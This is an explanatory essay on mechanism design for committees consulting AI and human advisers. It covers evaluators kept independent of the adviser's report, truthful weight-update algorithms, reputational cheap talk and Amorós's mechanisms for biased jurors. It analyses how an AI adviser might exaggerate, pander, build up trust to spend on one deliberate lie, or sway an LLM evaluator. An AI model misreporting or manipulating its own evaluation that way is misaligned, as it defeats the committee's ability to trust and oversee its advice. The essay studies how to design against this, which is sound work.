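A foundation that rewards an adviser when the chosen project succeeds needs someone to judge whether it did. If a language model makes that judgment and can read the adviser's report, the adviser may be able to influence its own evaluation. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, July 2026) proposes to prevent this with what it calls settlement factorization. The committee may use the adviser's report in its decision, but the verdict that determines the adviser's pay must be based on other evidence, such as audits, hidden tests or other advisers' reports. Using separate model calls for the decision and the evaluation is not enough if the evaluator still sees the report or a summary based on it.

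Della Penna applies this to recommendations as well as forecasts. The adviser's reward equals the value of its recommended option according to the independent verdict, whether or not the committee chose that option. An adviser with no outside interests then earns the most on average by recommending honestly.

Rewarding an adviser for good recommendations even when the panel rejects them removes an incentive to pander. Suppose the adviser thinks that E would succeed with probability 0.7 and A with probability 0.6, but it expects the panel to accept A for certain and E only 80% of the time. If the adviser earns one point per success and nothing for rejected recommendations, recommending E is worth 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 points and recommending A is worth 0.6, so it recommends A. If it earns a point whenever its recommendation is judged a success, even if the panel rejected it, recommending E is worth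 0.7 points, so it recommends E.

The result depends on what Della Penna calls action-neutrality, the assumption that the adviser's report does not change the probabilities of the possible verdicts. This holds if the committee can learn how every option would have done, for instance when an independent laboratory tests all the shortlisted prototypes. It also holds if the adviser assesses past grants whose results are already settled. But a foundation has no results for the applications it rejected, so it can compare the adviser's recommendations only among the projects it funded.

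The assumption fails when the committee always follows the advice and sees only the chosen option's outcome, as in the example of A and B. The adviser's report then determines which outcome is judged. An independent evaluator doesn't help, even a perfectly fair one, because the adviser still expects a score of 0.91 if B is funded and 0.76 if A is. Della Penna treats the possible solutions as interchangeable parts, including random choice, compensation rules, substitute outcomes that are available before the decision, and scoring advisers against each other. Giving the adviser a share in the project's success also still works, because a committee that always follows the advice always sees the recommended option's result.

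Della Penna also calculates how much influence over the verdict a committee can tolerate. Let *ε* be the most by which the probability of any verdict can differ from what it would be under an evaluator that never saw the report, and let *L* be the difference between the highest and lowest payment. The advantage of honesty then shrinks by at most 2*Lε*. With one point per success, *L* is 1 and recommending A is worth 0.5 more than recommending B. The evaluator might mark an honest recommendation of A down by *ε* and a false recommendation of B up by *ε*, which leaves an advantage of 0.5 − 2*ε*. If the adviser also has an outside interest in B worth 0.2 points, honesty pays for certain only if

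0.5 > 0.2 + 2*ε*,

so *ε* must be below 0.15. A guarantee for all cases would have to use the smallest advantage that could arise, which is close to zero when two proposals are almost equally good, though a wrong recommendation would then cost the foundation little.

Higher payments make the outside interest less important, but not the influence on the verdict. If the foundation pays ten points per success, the advantage of honesty rises to 5 and the outside interest stays at 0.2, but the possible loss from a swayed evaluator rises to 20*ε*. The limit on *ε* therefore rises only from 0.15 to 0.24, and no payment can raise it to 0.25. Influence on the verdict is a practical concern when language models are the evaluators. Della Penna cites evidence that they favour text they recognise as their own.

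Random audits reduce the influence directly. If an evaluator that never saw the report settles a random share of the decisions, *ε* falls in proportion to that share. With one point per success and an *ε* of 0.25, the foundation would have to settle more than 40% of its decisions this way to bring *ε* below 0.15.

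## Advisers that gain weight from their record

Committees tend to trust an adviser more after good forecasts and less after bad ones, so an adviser that wants influence has a reason to care how its forecasts turn out, even if it does not care what the committee chooses. Suppose a foundation runs pairs of pilot projects and must reserve follow-on money for one project in each pair before it sees the results. Several advisers report the probability that project A will beat project B on an agreed measure. Both pilots go ahead, so the foundation always learns which one did better.

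The standard way to turn such a record into trust is the weighted majority algorithm, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994. Each adviser starts with a weight of 1. An adviser that reports 0.8 puts 80% of its weight behind A and 20% behind B, and the foundation backs the project with more weight behind it. When the result comes in, the foundation multiplies each adviser's weight by

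1 − *η* × loss,

where the loss lies between 0 and 1 and *η*, the learning rate, controls how quickly the weights change. The absolute loss is the distance between the forecast and the result. An adviser that reports 0.8 loses 0.2 if A wins and 0.8 if B wins, so with *η* = 0.1 its weight falls by 2% or 8%.

If the advisers are honest, the foundation's total loss is at most

2(1 + *η*)*m* + 2 ln *n*/*η*,

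where *n* is the number of advisers and *m* is the total loss of the best one. If the foundation instead picks A with a probability equal to A's share of the weight, this limit halves. The guarantee holds for any sequence of results, and the foundation doesn't need to know beforehand which adviser is best. With five advisers, 1,000 decisions and a best adviser that loses 200, the randomised version loses at most 236 if *η* is 0.1. The guarantee is much weaker for a short record. Over 40 decisions with a best adviser that loses 8, the limit is about 15 even with the most favourable *η*, while tossing a coin would lose 20.

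### Why exaggeration pays

Suppose an adviser believes that A will beat B with probability 0.6. If it reports *q*, its expected absolute loss is

0.6(1 − *q*) + 0.4*q* = 0.6 − 0.2*q*.

Under absolute loss, an adviser that believes a result has a probability of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.48 if it reports 0.6 and 0.40 if it reports 1. An adviser trying to gain weight should therefore always claim to be certain of whichever result it thinks more likely.

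Exaggeration can change the decision. If three equally weighted advisers hold probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95, the average is 0.62 and the foundation should back A. If they exaggerate, they report 0, 0 and 1, the average falls to 0.33, and the foundation backs B.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, worked out how much damage this can do. Their motivating example was the website FiveThirtyEight, which at the time rated pollsters mainly by absolute loss. Suppose two advisers always report opposite certainties, and the foundation backs the wrong project 100 times in a row. One adviser is wrong each time, so the better adviser has a reported loss of at most 50. But if the adviser that was wrong actually thought the chances were nearly even, its true loss each time was only about 0.5. The better adviser's true loss is then at most about 25, a quarter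 of the foundation's loss. With honest advisers, the same algorithm would lose at most about twice as much as the best adviser over a long run.

### Truthful weight updates

An adviser's expected new weight is its old weight times the expected multiplier, so it does best to be honest exactly when the multiplier, as a function of its report and the result, is a proper scoring rule. Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that this remains true if several advisers coordinate to maximise their combined weight. The multiplier must also stay positive, which rules out scores such as the logarithmic one, which can give a confident error an infinite penalty.

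The simplest fix is to replace the absolute loss with its square. The adviser that believes 0.6 then has an expected loss of 0.24 if it reports honestly and 0.40 if it claims certainty. This solves the problem if the foundation also measures its loss by the square. But if the foundation must back A or B, and all wrong choices are equally bad, it is counting its errors, which amounts to absolute loss. It then has to update weights by squared loss even though it wants to minimize absolute loss.

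Absolute and squared loss can rank the same advisers differently. Suppose one adviser always reports 0.5, while on every question one of two others reports 0 and the other reports 1, and each is right half the time. All three have an average absolute loss of 0.5. The cautious adviser's average squared loss is 0.25 and the others' is 0.5, so the cautious one gains weight without being any more useful. If it later starts making confident errors, the foundation will follow it for a long time before its weight drops back. Every rule that gives advisers a strict reason to be honest has this weakness, because it must make an adviser that believes the probability is 0.5 prefer reporting 0.5 to claiming certainty.

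Roughgarden and Schrijvers used such sequences to prove that self-interested advisers are strictly harder to learn from than honest ones. Under absolute loss, no truthful weight update that always backs the heavier side can match the factor of two achievable with honest advisers, and under mild technical conditions, no untruthful one can either. The table compares the foundation's worst-case loss with that of the best adviser's true beliefs over a long run.

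| How the foundation chooses | Honest advisers, standard update | Self-interested advisers, standard update | Self-interested advisers, best truthful update in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always backs the heavier side | At most 2 times | At least 4 times | At most 3.41 times |
| Chooses at random, guided by the weights | At most 1 time | At least 2 times | At most 2.62 times |

Typical results are much better. In a simulation with ten advisers that alternated between well-informed and poorly informed spells, the standard update with exaggerating advisers ended up 15% to 20% worse than the best adviser, while the truthful updates were within 5% of it after 2,000 rounds.

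### Influence as a share

Doubling every adviser's weight changes no decision, so an adviser's weight matters only relative to the others' weights. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) therefore assumes that an adviser wants a larger share of the total weight. Under this assumption, scoring advisers by squared loss is no longer enough to make honesty optimal.

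Suppose three advisers have equal weights and *η* is 0.4. The first believes that A's chance of winning is 0.5, and the other two report 0. If A wins, the other two lose a lot of weight, so each unit of the first adviser's weight gives it a larger share. A good score therefore adds more to its share when A wins, and it does best to report about 0.53. The gain is only about 0.0001 of the total weight, but the adviser still has a reason to overstate the chance of the result that would prove its rivals wrong.

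Freeman and colleagues remove this incentive by updating the shares directly. If an adviser has share *s* and loss *ℓ*, its new share is

*s*[1 − *η*(*ℓ* − *ℓ̄*)],

where *ℓ̄* is the average loss of all the advisers, weighted by their shares. Advisers that do better than average gain exactly what the others lose, so the shares still add up to 1 and the foundation never has to divide by a total. In the example, if the first adviser reports 0.5 and A wins, the losses are 0.25, 1 and 1, and the shares become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

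Part of *ℓ̄* is the adviser's own loss, so each extra unit of loss lowers its share by *ηs*(1 − *s*). This amount is the same whichever project wins and whatever the others report. The adviser therefore maximises its expected share in the next round by minimising its expected loss, and with a proper score it does that by reporting honestly.

The foundation's total loss exceeds that of the best adviser by at most 2√(*T* ln *K*), where *T* is the number of decisions and *K* the number of advisers. With five advisers, the average excess per decision is therefore at most 0.08 after 1,000 decisions and 0.40 after 40. The bound after 40 decisions is useless as a guarantee, because always forecasting 0.5 gives a squared loss of only 0.25 per decision.

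Freeman and colleagues tested the method on forecasts of American football games from a FiveThirtyEight contest, with 267 games in each of two seasons. More than 15,000 people took part each season, but only 302 in the first and 375 in the second forecast every game. The researchers drew random groups of these forecasters and ran several algorithms on their forecasts. The truthful update did almost exactly as well as the standard one with the same learning rule, though Hedge, another standard algorithm, did better than both. The experiment could not show whether the truthful update made anyone more honest, because the forecasters had already made their forecasts for the FiveThirtyEight contest, which had its own leaderboard.

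### Advisers that plan further ahead

The argument for honesty under Freeman and colleagues' update covers only the next round. They give an example in which an adviser believes 0.7 in one round and 0.6 in the next, while its only rival reports 0.4 and then 0. The adviser's expected gain in the second round is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is its share of the total weight, so the gain is highest when *s* is one half. The adviser therefore prefers a steady share to a volatile one, and can gain by making its first forecast slightly less extreme. With *η* at 0.5, the largest value the method allows, its best first report is about 0.694, and it gains about four millionths of the total weight. When they wrote, it was an open question whether larger gains were possible in other cases.

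Standard methods also keep advisers close to honest when the record is long. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) describes an earlier result for a standard algorithm and advisers that value influence in all later rounds. No such adviser gains by moving its report further from its belief than a distance proportional to 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds. The paper extends approximate honesty to committees that pick several advisers at once.

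Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, found a method that makes honesty strictly best for an adviser, however far ahead the adviser looks. Before each decision, the foundation holds a separate lottery for every past event. In each lottery, it draws one adviser at random and gives that adviser a penalty point with probability 1/2 + *ℓ*/4, where *ℓ* is the adviser's loss on that event. The adviser with the fewest points guides the decision, and the foundation holds all the lotteries again before the next one.

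An adviser that gives an event a 0.6 probability and reports this honestly has an expected squared loss of 0.24, so if the lottery draws it, it gets a point with probability 0.56. If it instead reports that the event is certain, its chance of a point rises to 0.60. Its report on an event affects only its own chance of a point for that event, and an extra point can never help it. The lottery must draw only one adviser per event, because if every adviser could get a point for the same event, the result would also affect how many points the rivals got, and a point might matter more after one result than after the other.

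The proof requires a strictly proper loss, under which an adviser minimizes its expected loss only by reporting its true belief. It also assumes that the advisers' beliefs are fixed before the first round and that each adviser considers the events independent. These are strong assumptions for a committee. A recession could cause many projects to fail at once, and an adviser that sees one vaccine trial fail should become more doubtful about the next.

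The method also learns more slowly, because it uses only one adviser's loss per event. Its excess loss grows in proportion to √(*TN*) log *T* for *N* advisers, compared with √(*T* log *N*) for the best methods for honest advisers. Ignoring constants, and even without the log *T* factor, the first rate is about 1.8 times the second for five advisers and 4.7 times for 100. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that some dependence on √*N* is unavoidable but have not proved it.

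None of these methods protects against an adviser that builds up influence to use on one decision it cares about. Under Freeman and colleagues' update with learning rate *η*, an adviser with share *s* of the weight loses at most *ηs*(1 − *s*) for a single false forecast. With two advisers and the learning rate they recommend for 1,000 decisions, an adviser with half the weight would lose less than 0.7 percentage points. Slow learning keeps one unlucky forecast from ruining a good adviser, but it also means that an adviser loses little weight for one deliberate lie. The foundation could scale each loss by the importance of the decision, but only if it knows beforehand which decisions matter most to the adviser.

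### Trying to look well informed

Many committees judge how good an adviser is without using a formula. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, studied an adviser that wants this judgment to be as favorable as possible. The evaluator compares the adviser's report with the eventual result and draws the best available conclusion about the adviser's ability. Even then, the adviser usually isn't honest.

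In the simplest case, the adviser's evidence points to either A or B, and neither the adviser nor the panel knows how reliable it is. Suppose the evidence is right 70% of the time on average. If the panel initially gives A a probability of 0.8 and the adviser's evidence favours B, the probability of A falls only to 0.63. A is still more likely than B, so the adviser reports A to be proved right. A panel that understands this learns nothing from the report. Honest reporting is possible only if the panel's initial probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7.

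Consulting more advisers doesn't help by itself. Two independent pieces of evidence for B would lower the probability of A to 0.42, so the panel should back B, but each adviser has the same reason to report A. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that even concern about relative reputation doesn't change this incentive if the advisers' evidence is independent given the result and their abilities, and if each adviser maximises an expected payoff that depends on everyone's abilities.

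With more detailed evidence, some loss of information is almost unavoidable. Suppose a panel expects a project to score about 50, and the adviser's analysis gives 70. If the two are equally reliable, the best estimate is 60. Suppose also that the panel expects the adviser to report the raw result of its analysis, and judges it by how close its report is to the final score. The adviser then does better to report 60 than 70, and the panel combines that 60 with its own expectation and arrives at 55. A panel that knows about this incentive can't assume the reported figure is the raw result, but it can still believe a report of "above 50" or "below 50".

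Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that if an adviser's evidence varies continuously and reveals something about the adviser's ability, full honesty is impossible for almost all combinations of prior beliefs and attitudes to reputation. In one of the exceptions, the panel has no prior expectation for the adviser to lean towards.

The pressure can reverse if the adviser knows how good it is. Better advisers have more reason to depart from the panel's expectation, so extreme estimates suggest ability. If the panel takes the report as the adviser's best estimate, an adviser whose estimate of 60 is above the panel's expectation has an incentive to report a higher number to appear more able.

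Experiments with people support the theory only in part. Renes and Visser (2024) report in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them* that Meloso and colleagues found advisers were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts. In Renes and Visser's own laboratory experiment, pairs of participants decided whether to go ahead with a risky project, and others assessed their ability. Conflicting evidence within a pair showed that at least one member was poorly informed, and going ahead anyway could hide the disagreement. Evaluators gave higher ratings to pairs that went ahead, but pairs paid for good ratings hid disagreements no more often than other pairs. About half of the members paid for ratings made statements that depended on their evidence, although the theory predicts that their statements carry no information.

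### Which way the pressure runs

| How the committee judges the adviser | Likely direction of a misreport |
|---|---|
| Absolute loss | Towards certainty in the likelier result |
| Squared loss, adviser wants raw weight | None |
| Squared loss, weights divided by their total | Slightly towards the result that would prove rivals wrong |
| Members infer ability, adviser unsure of its own | Towards the answer they expect |
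| Members infer ability from best estimates, adviser knows its own | Away from the answer they expect |

Leaderboards can also encourage extreme reports. Sadeghi and Fazel note that pollsters may take risks to climb a public ranking. An adviser in tenth place has little to lose from a bold forecast if the committee keeps only the top adviser.

Exaggeration and conformity can lead to the same report. If the panel gives A a probability of 0.8 and the adviser's evidence lowers this to 0.63, an adviser scored by absolute loss reports that A is certain, and one that wants to look well informed also backs A. The effects of exaggeration and conformity differ most when the question has many possible answers, as with a project's score. An AI adviser might face both pressures if software sets its weight but committee members decide whether to renew its use. The committee could remove the pressure to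 exaggerate by changing the formula that sets the weight. The pressure to conform is harder to remove, though hiding the panel's views from the adviser helps, as it does against pandering.

### From forecasts to rankings

To apply these results to rankings, a committee needs a loss for a whole ranking. The simplest option is to treat the ranking as a set of pairwise claims and use the share that turn out wrong as the loss. If an adviser reports A, B, C and the projects finish B, A, C, one of its three claims is wrong and its loss is 1/3. A rival that reported C, B, A has a loss of 2/3. If each had half the weight and *η* is 0.2, Freeman and colleagues' formula raises the first adviser's weight to 0.517.

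*Incentive-compatible Bandits* (Zimmert and Marinov, 2024) gives the general argument for this. In its setting, an adviser can make any kind of recommendation that has a loss. If the adviser's chance of selection in the next round falls linearly with its loss, it does best to recommend whatever it expects to have the lowest loss. Exaggeration is not a problem here, since a ranking shows only which project the adviser thinks is likelier to win. If the committee also wants to know how confident the adviser is, it can ask for a probability for each pair of projects and average the squared losses.

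The adviser will then report the ranking with the fewest expected errors, which may not be the one the committee wants. Suppose A is certain to be worth 1, while B is worth 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. A beats B 60% of the time, so the adviser ranks A first, although B is worth 4 on average. A foundation that cares about total value should use a loss based on value. Pairs that share a project are not independent, which adds a complication when advisers plan ahead. A committee using the lottery from Komiyama and colleagues should therefore treat the whole ranking as one event. Komiyama and colleagues say their results extend to any finite set of outcomes, which would include the set of all possible finishing orders.

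All of this assumes that the committee sees how the projects turn out. If it funds only one, it can't check how the adviser ranked any pair. Among the proposals that went to specialists in the "la Caixa" round, only 0.3% of pairs consisted of two funded projects. The adviser's report may also affect which pairs the committee can check, whereas Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that it doesn't affect what the evaluator later observes. An adviser that wants to look well informed risks nothing by ranking a proposal too low to win funding, because nobody will see whether it would have succeeded.

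The committee can still reward a good first choice by drawing one adviser at random according to the shares, funding the project that adviser recommends and updating the shares using only that project's result. This fits Zimmert and Marinov's setting, in which the committee sees only the selected adviser's loss. The adviser then has a reason to recommend the best project, but no reason to rank the others honestly. Learning is also slow. With three advisers, one of Zimmert and Marinov's guarantees still allows an average excess loss of 0.43 per decision after 1,000 decisions.

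To test the rest of the ranking, the committee could choose at random and reweight the losses, as in Chen and Kash's scheme. But reweighting can enlarge a loss enough to push an adviser's share below zero. Freeman and colleagues found the same problem in the case where the committee sees only one adviser's report. If the committee has a 1% chance of observing a pair, and the ranking consists of only that pair, the learning rate has to be about 0.01 or less. A panel makes only a few dozen decisions a year, so over that time the adviser's influence would barely respond to its record.

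## Checking one adviser against another

A committee that never learns how its options would have turned out cannot score an adviser by results, but it may be able to compare several advisers that have the same information. Suppose a foundation wants to buy one of three grant-management systems, A, B and C. Each vendor supplies an AI adviser that has tested all three systems and favours the vendor's own. The foundation can't tell which system is best, and it won't find out later, because it will use only one.

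Amorós (2006), in *Eliciting Socially Optimal Rankings from Unfair Jurors*, studied when a designer can get such a group to report the truth. In his main example, every member of a gymnastics jury knows the true ranking of the contestants, but nobody can prove it to the designer. Jurors may want to place friends high and enemies low. The designer knows some of these biases but not the jurors' full preferences.

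Much depends on which contestants a juror can compare fairly. A juror is impartial between two contestants if, whenever two rankings differ only in that these two neighbours have swapped places, it prefers the ranking that has them in their true order. This is a weak requirement, since A's adviser can be impartial between B and C even if it prefers A in first place whatever the true ranking is.

### Every pair needs an impartial judge

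Amorós proved that no mechanism can reliably produce the true ranking unless, for every pair of contestants, at least one juror is impartial between them. Suppose the jurors are advisers and none is impartial between A and B. They may then want the same outcomes whether the true ranking is A, B, C or B, A, C. If so, they face the same choices with the same preferences, and any equilibrium in one case is also an equilibrium in the other. A mechanism that produces A, B, C when that is the true ranking can therefore also produce it when the true ranking is B, A, C.

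The condition fails when all the advisers share one bias. If all three wanted A to win, they would all put A first whatever they knew, and adding more advisers with the same bias would not help. At most, the foundation could learn which of B and C is better. Advisers with different favourites are much more useful, because if three advisers each favour a different product and have no other bias, at least one of them is impartial between any two products, however many products there are.

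The foundation also has to know which adviser is impartial between which products. Suppose one adviser is impartial between A and B while another prefers A, and the foundation doesn't know which is which. If the advisers are about to settle on B, A, C when A is better, the impartial adviser needs some way to correct the ranking. But if the foundation gives that power to the biased one, that adviser will put A first even when B is better. In our example, the foundation can identify the biases fairly easily from the vendors' names, unless one vendor secretly has a stake in another's product.

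### Three vendors' advisers

The most direct way to use this impartiality is to let each vendor's adviser judge the other two products. Suppose the true order is A, C, B.

| Products compared | Judge | Honest verdict | Verdict if C's adviser lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | A's adviser | C is better | C is better |
| A and C | B's adviser | A is better | A is better |
| A and B | C's adviser | A is better | B is better |
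| Result | | A, C, B | A beats C, C beats B, B beats A |

C's adviser turns the verdicts into a cycle by falsely ranking B above A. If the foundation settles cycles by drawing a random order, the lie raises C's chance of coming first from 0 to 1/3, but it also risks dropping C from second place to third. If the adviser values first place at 1 and third place at 0, it gains on average from lying when it values second place at less than 1/2. Second place is usually worth nothing when the foundation buys only one product, so the adviser has a clear reason to lie.

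If a cycle means that the foundation buys nothing, C's adviser gains nothing by creating one. The other two advisers can't gain by lying either. A false verdict from A's adviser would produce the ranking A, B, C, and one from B's adviser would produce C, A, B, so neither adviser would improve its own product's position.

If every vendor would rather come second than see no award, honesty is the only equilibrium without random verdicts. If the verdicts form a false ranking, some neighbouring pair is in the wrong order, and the adviser that judges this pair does better by correcting it. If they form a cycle, each product has one win and one loss, so any adviser can put its own product second by reversing its verdict.

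This depends on cancellation hurting the vendors that would have lost anyway. If the foundation responds to a cycle by holding a new tender, C's vendor gets another chance, and lying becomes worthwhile again. A foundation that urgently needs the software may also be unwilling to go without it. The rule also punishes honest mistakes. If each verdict is independently wrong 10% of the time, the verdicts form a cycle 9% of the time, and the foundation can't tell from the cycle which adviser was wrong.

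### How Amorós's mechanism works

Amorós's own mechanism doesn't need to cancel the award. Each juror announces a full ranking and a permutation, which is an instruction for rearranging contestants, such as "exchange A and C". There must be at least three jurors. The mechanism then follows three rules:

1. If all the rankings agree, that ranking is the result.
2. If all but one agree, the agreed ranking normally stands. The dissenter's ranking replaces it only if one can get there by swapping neighbours, one pair at a time, without swapping any pair twice. The dissenter must be impartial between the two contestants in every swap.
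3. In all other cases, the mechanism starts from one particular juror's ranking and applies all the permutations to it in turn.

Suppose the three advisers all report the true ranking, A, C, B. If C's adviser alone switches to C, A, B, the result stays the same, because changing it would require swapping A and C, and the adviser has a stake in C. It is impartial only between A and B, which aren't neighbours in the agreed ranking, so it can't change the result. B's adviser could put C above A, and A's adviser could put B above C, but neither has a reason to, because each is impartial between the products it could swap.

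The mechanism also has to prevent the advisers from settling on a false ranking. If all three falsely report A, B, C, the second rule lets A's adviser correct the ranking to A, C, B, which it prefers. When the third rule applies, any adviser can produce any ranking by choosing the right permutation, so an adviser that is impartial between two misplaced neighbours can always put them in the correct order. If two advisers agree on a false ranking and the other dissents, one of the two can trigger the third rule by proposing a ranking that differs from both.

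The proof assumes that each adviser correctly predicts what the others will report, and the mechanism is not strategyproof. A strategyproof way to choose the best contestants would require at least one completely unbiased juror. It is also odd to ask jurors for the permutations. *Eliciting the deserving winner in the presence of enemies* (Amorós, 2025) describes the mechanism from the published version of Amorós's earlier paper as a variation on a general construction by the economist Eric Maskin that critics have called unnatural.

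### Speaking in turn

In a more natural procedure, the advisers take turns naming the product that should win. Amorós (2011), in *A natural mechanism to choose the deserving winner*, proposed a simple mechanism for jurors who each favour a different contestant. The 2025 paper gives another, which works as follows when no adviser has an enemy. If an adviser names a rival product, that product wins immediately. If it names its own product, the turn passes to the next adviser. The last adviser can choose any product, including its own.

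We can find the outcome by working backwards from the last turn, a method called backward induction. Suppose there are four products, C is the best, and the advisers speak in alphabetical order.

- D's adviser would name D if its turn came.
- C's adviser therefore can't get C chosen. If it names C, the turn passes and D wins. It will settle for whichever rival it prefers, and that might be B.
- If so, B's adviser will name B to pass the turn on, and B will win. Otherwise, it will name C, the best of its rivals.
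- A's adviser, which speaks first, can't get A chosen whatever it does. It prefers C to B because C is the best product, so it names C, and C wins.

C wins even though its adviser never speaks. The same procedure can fail with only three products. Suppose B is best and C's adviser speaks last. B's adviser can't get B chosen, so it will name A if it prefers A to C. A's adviser can then name A, pass the turn on and win. With four products, an earlier adviser could have prevented this by naming B.

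Other procedures work with three. Amorós (2015), in *Subgame perfect implementation of the deserving winner of a competition*, looked for mechanisms in which jurors only take turns naming a winner, and naming the true one is always part of an equilibrium. With three contestants, an impartial juror for every pair isn't enough. The designer must also know a friend or an enemy of at least one juror, and must let that juror speak first. Knowing this bias helps because it reduces the number of possible preferences the mechanism has to work for. The foundation meets this requirement because it knows which product each adviser favours. Moskalenko, in *A mechanism to pick the deserving winner*, proposed voting by veto as an alternative.

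Amorós (2023), in *Implementing optimal scholarship assignments via backward induction*, studied how a committee can produce a full ranking when academic advisers each favour their own student. He found that some of the best-known sequential procedures used in practice don't produce the true ranking, and proposed two that do, one of them for exactly three students.

Rivalries make the task harder, and with three products a single rivalry makes it impossible. If A's adviser wants above all to keep B from winning, no adviser is impartial between B and C, because the other two each favor their own product. Vendors often have a particular competitor they want to hurt, so the foundation shouldn't assume that its advisers care only about their own products.

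With four or more products, the mechanism can work despite some rivalries. In the 2025 version, an adviser with an enemy can still name its enemy, which ends the process, or name its own product, which passes the turn on. If the adviser names any other product, another adviser that is impartial between that product and the enemy chooses between them. This keeps an adviser from using its turn to block an enemy that deserves to win. Amorós proved that the mechanism always selects the best product if every pair of products has an impartial adviser and the advisers speak in a suitable order.

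The order in which the advisers speak matters. In one of his examples, A's adviser has B as an enemy, B's has C, C's has A, and D's has none. The mechanism works if the advisers speak in the order C, D, B, A. If the last two swap, D can win when A is the best. The foundation therefore has to know who the enemies are before it can set the order. With four products, the condition also fails if two advisers have the same enemy, which might easily happen when several vendors compete against a market leader.

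These sequential mechanisms don't require the committee to use the permutations, but they depend on each adviser working out what every later adviser would do. If one adviser near the end of the sequence reasons badly, that can change what all the earlier ones should say. A committee using AI advisers would need to test whether they reason this way before relying on the proofs.

### Advice from two experts without a fixed rule

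A committee often listens to its advisers and then does what seems best. This is cheap talk with more than one sender. Suppose two advisers know the right size of a grant on a scale from 0 to 1. Both want a grant larger than that, one by 0.1 and the other by 0.2. The committee asks each for a figure at the same time and awards the smaller one.

If one adviser is honest, the other can't gain by lying. A higher figure has no effect, and a lower one reduces an award that the adviser already considers too small. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to tell the truth, even though they are biased in the same direction. This works because the award they want still depends on the right amount, unlike three advisers that want A to win whatever the truth is. But the equilibrium is fragile, because either adviser can exaggerate without risk, and if both do, the award goes up.

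Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in 2001 how opposite biases can also keep advisers in check. Suppose the right amount is 0.5, one adviser wants 0.6 and the other 0.4. The adviser that wants more speaks first, and the other may contradict it. As Glynia (2022) explains in *Essays on Information Economics*, the panel ignores the contradiction if accepting it would benefit the second adviser when the first adviser's figure is true, and otherwise accepts it.

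If the first adviser, which wants a larger award, honestly reports 0.5, the panel ignores any reply from the second adviser between 0.3 and 0.5. The second adviser could get 0.3, but that is no closer to its ideal of 0.4 than 0.5 is. If the first adviser reports 0.55 instead, the panel ignores replies between 0.35 and 0.55. The second adviser can now get 0.35, which it prefers to 0.55, so the exaggeration lowers the award from 0.5 to 0.35.

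The check fails near the end of the scale. If the right amount is 0.1 and the first report is 0.15, the panel ignores every lower figure, and the exaggeration succeeds. Published accounts differ on what Krishna and Morgan proved. Glynia says they obtained full revelation when experts with opposite biases speak in turn. Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021), in *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*, write that Krishna and Morgan obtained it with simultaneous reports and ruled it out with sequential ones.

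Comparing reports becomes much less effective when the advisers make even small errors. In the example with two upward biases, honest figures would usually differ slightly, and the panel would award the lower one. Each adviser's figure would be the lower one about half the time, so each adviser would now gain by exaggerating. With opposite biases, the panel no longer knows exactly which replies would serve the second adviser's interests, because the two advisers have different estimates of the right amount.

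Glynia shows that full revelation is impossible when both experts observe the truth with noise. The panel can still learn everything the first expert observed by ignoring a wider range of replies, but only if the experts have opposite biases and everyone knows how the errors arise. Glynia also reports a 2017 result by Lu that, when nobody knows how the errors arise, the only equilibria that survive are close to those with a single expert. The errors of AI systems are poorly understood, so a committee shouldn't expect a second AI adviser to reveal much more just because it has the opposite bias.

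In 2002, Marco Battaglini found a way to avoid comparing reports when a decision has more than one dimension. Suppose the right sizes of two grants, X and Y, are 40 and 60 thousand euros. One adviser wants both to be 10 thousand larger, and a second wants only X to be 10 thousand larger. The panel asks the first adviser for the size of X and the second for the total, and Y gets the remainder.

The adviser that wants both grants increased can now only move money between them. If its loss is the sum of the squared gaps from its ideal amounts of 50 and 70, an honest report gives it a loss of 10² + 10² = 200. Reporting 41 for X would leave 59 for Y and raise the loss to 9² + 11² = 202. The adviser that sets the total can only change Y, and it has no bias about Y, so it is honest too. As with Chakraborty and Harbaugh's rankings, each adviser has a reason to tell the truth about a trade-off even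 though it would exaggerate an amount.

Errors matter less here because the panel doesn't check one answer against the other. According to Glynia, Battaglini later showed that, in a specific model with noisy observations, a panel can learn everything both experts know. Limits on the possible decisions are a bigger problem. Ambrus and Takahashi found in 2008 that Battaglini's original result depends on there being no such limits, but a real panel has a fixed budget and can't award a negative amount.

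When two reports conflict, a panel may know that one is false without knowing which. In a model by Atakan and colleagues, the panel solves this by punishing both experts. The two experts have the same interests and first choose what evidence to collect. If they choose the same study, they see the same result, so any disagreement shows that one has lied. The panel then takes an action that both experts like less than what honest reports would have led to, whatever the study found.

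In one of their examples, the panel initially gives a hypothesis a probability of 45%. The experts choose a study that moves this to either 30% or 60%. A single expert would misreport both results. With two experts, the panel responds to a disagreement as if the probability were 40%, and its action leaves neither expert anything to gain by lying. The panel is willing to carry out this punishment because the action is a best response to a belief the panel could reasonably hold. Cancelling a purchase may not be a best response to any such belief.

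But the study is the one that best serves the experts. In the same example, if the experts chose a study that fully revealed the truth, they would no longer report it honestly. A panel that relies on this method should therefore look closely at who decides which tests the advisers run.

### When the committee doesn't know who is biased

All these methods use the advisers' biases, which the committee may not know. *Fake Experts* (Lahr and Winkelmann, 2019) considers a decision-maker who consults several experts about a yes-or-no question. Each expert has independent evidence, sometimes strong and sometimes weak. Most share the decision-maker's interests, but some are partisans who want a particular answer, yes or no, regardless of the truth. The decision-maker can't tell which experts are partisans.

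Without partisans, the experts report their real beliefs, and the decision-maker gives more weight to more confident reports. Partisans exploit this by copying the most confident experts on their side, so the decision-maker has to treat extreme reports as less informative than they appear. Moderate reports keep their full weight because partisans have no reason to send them.

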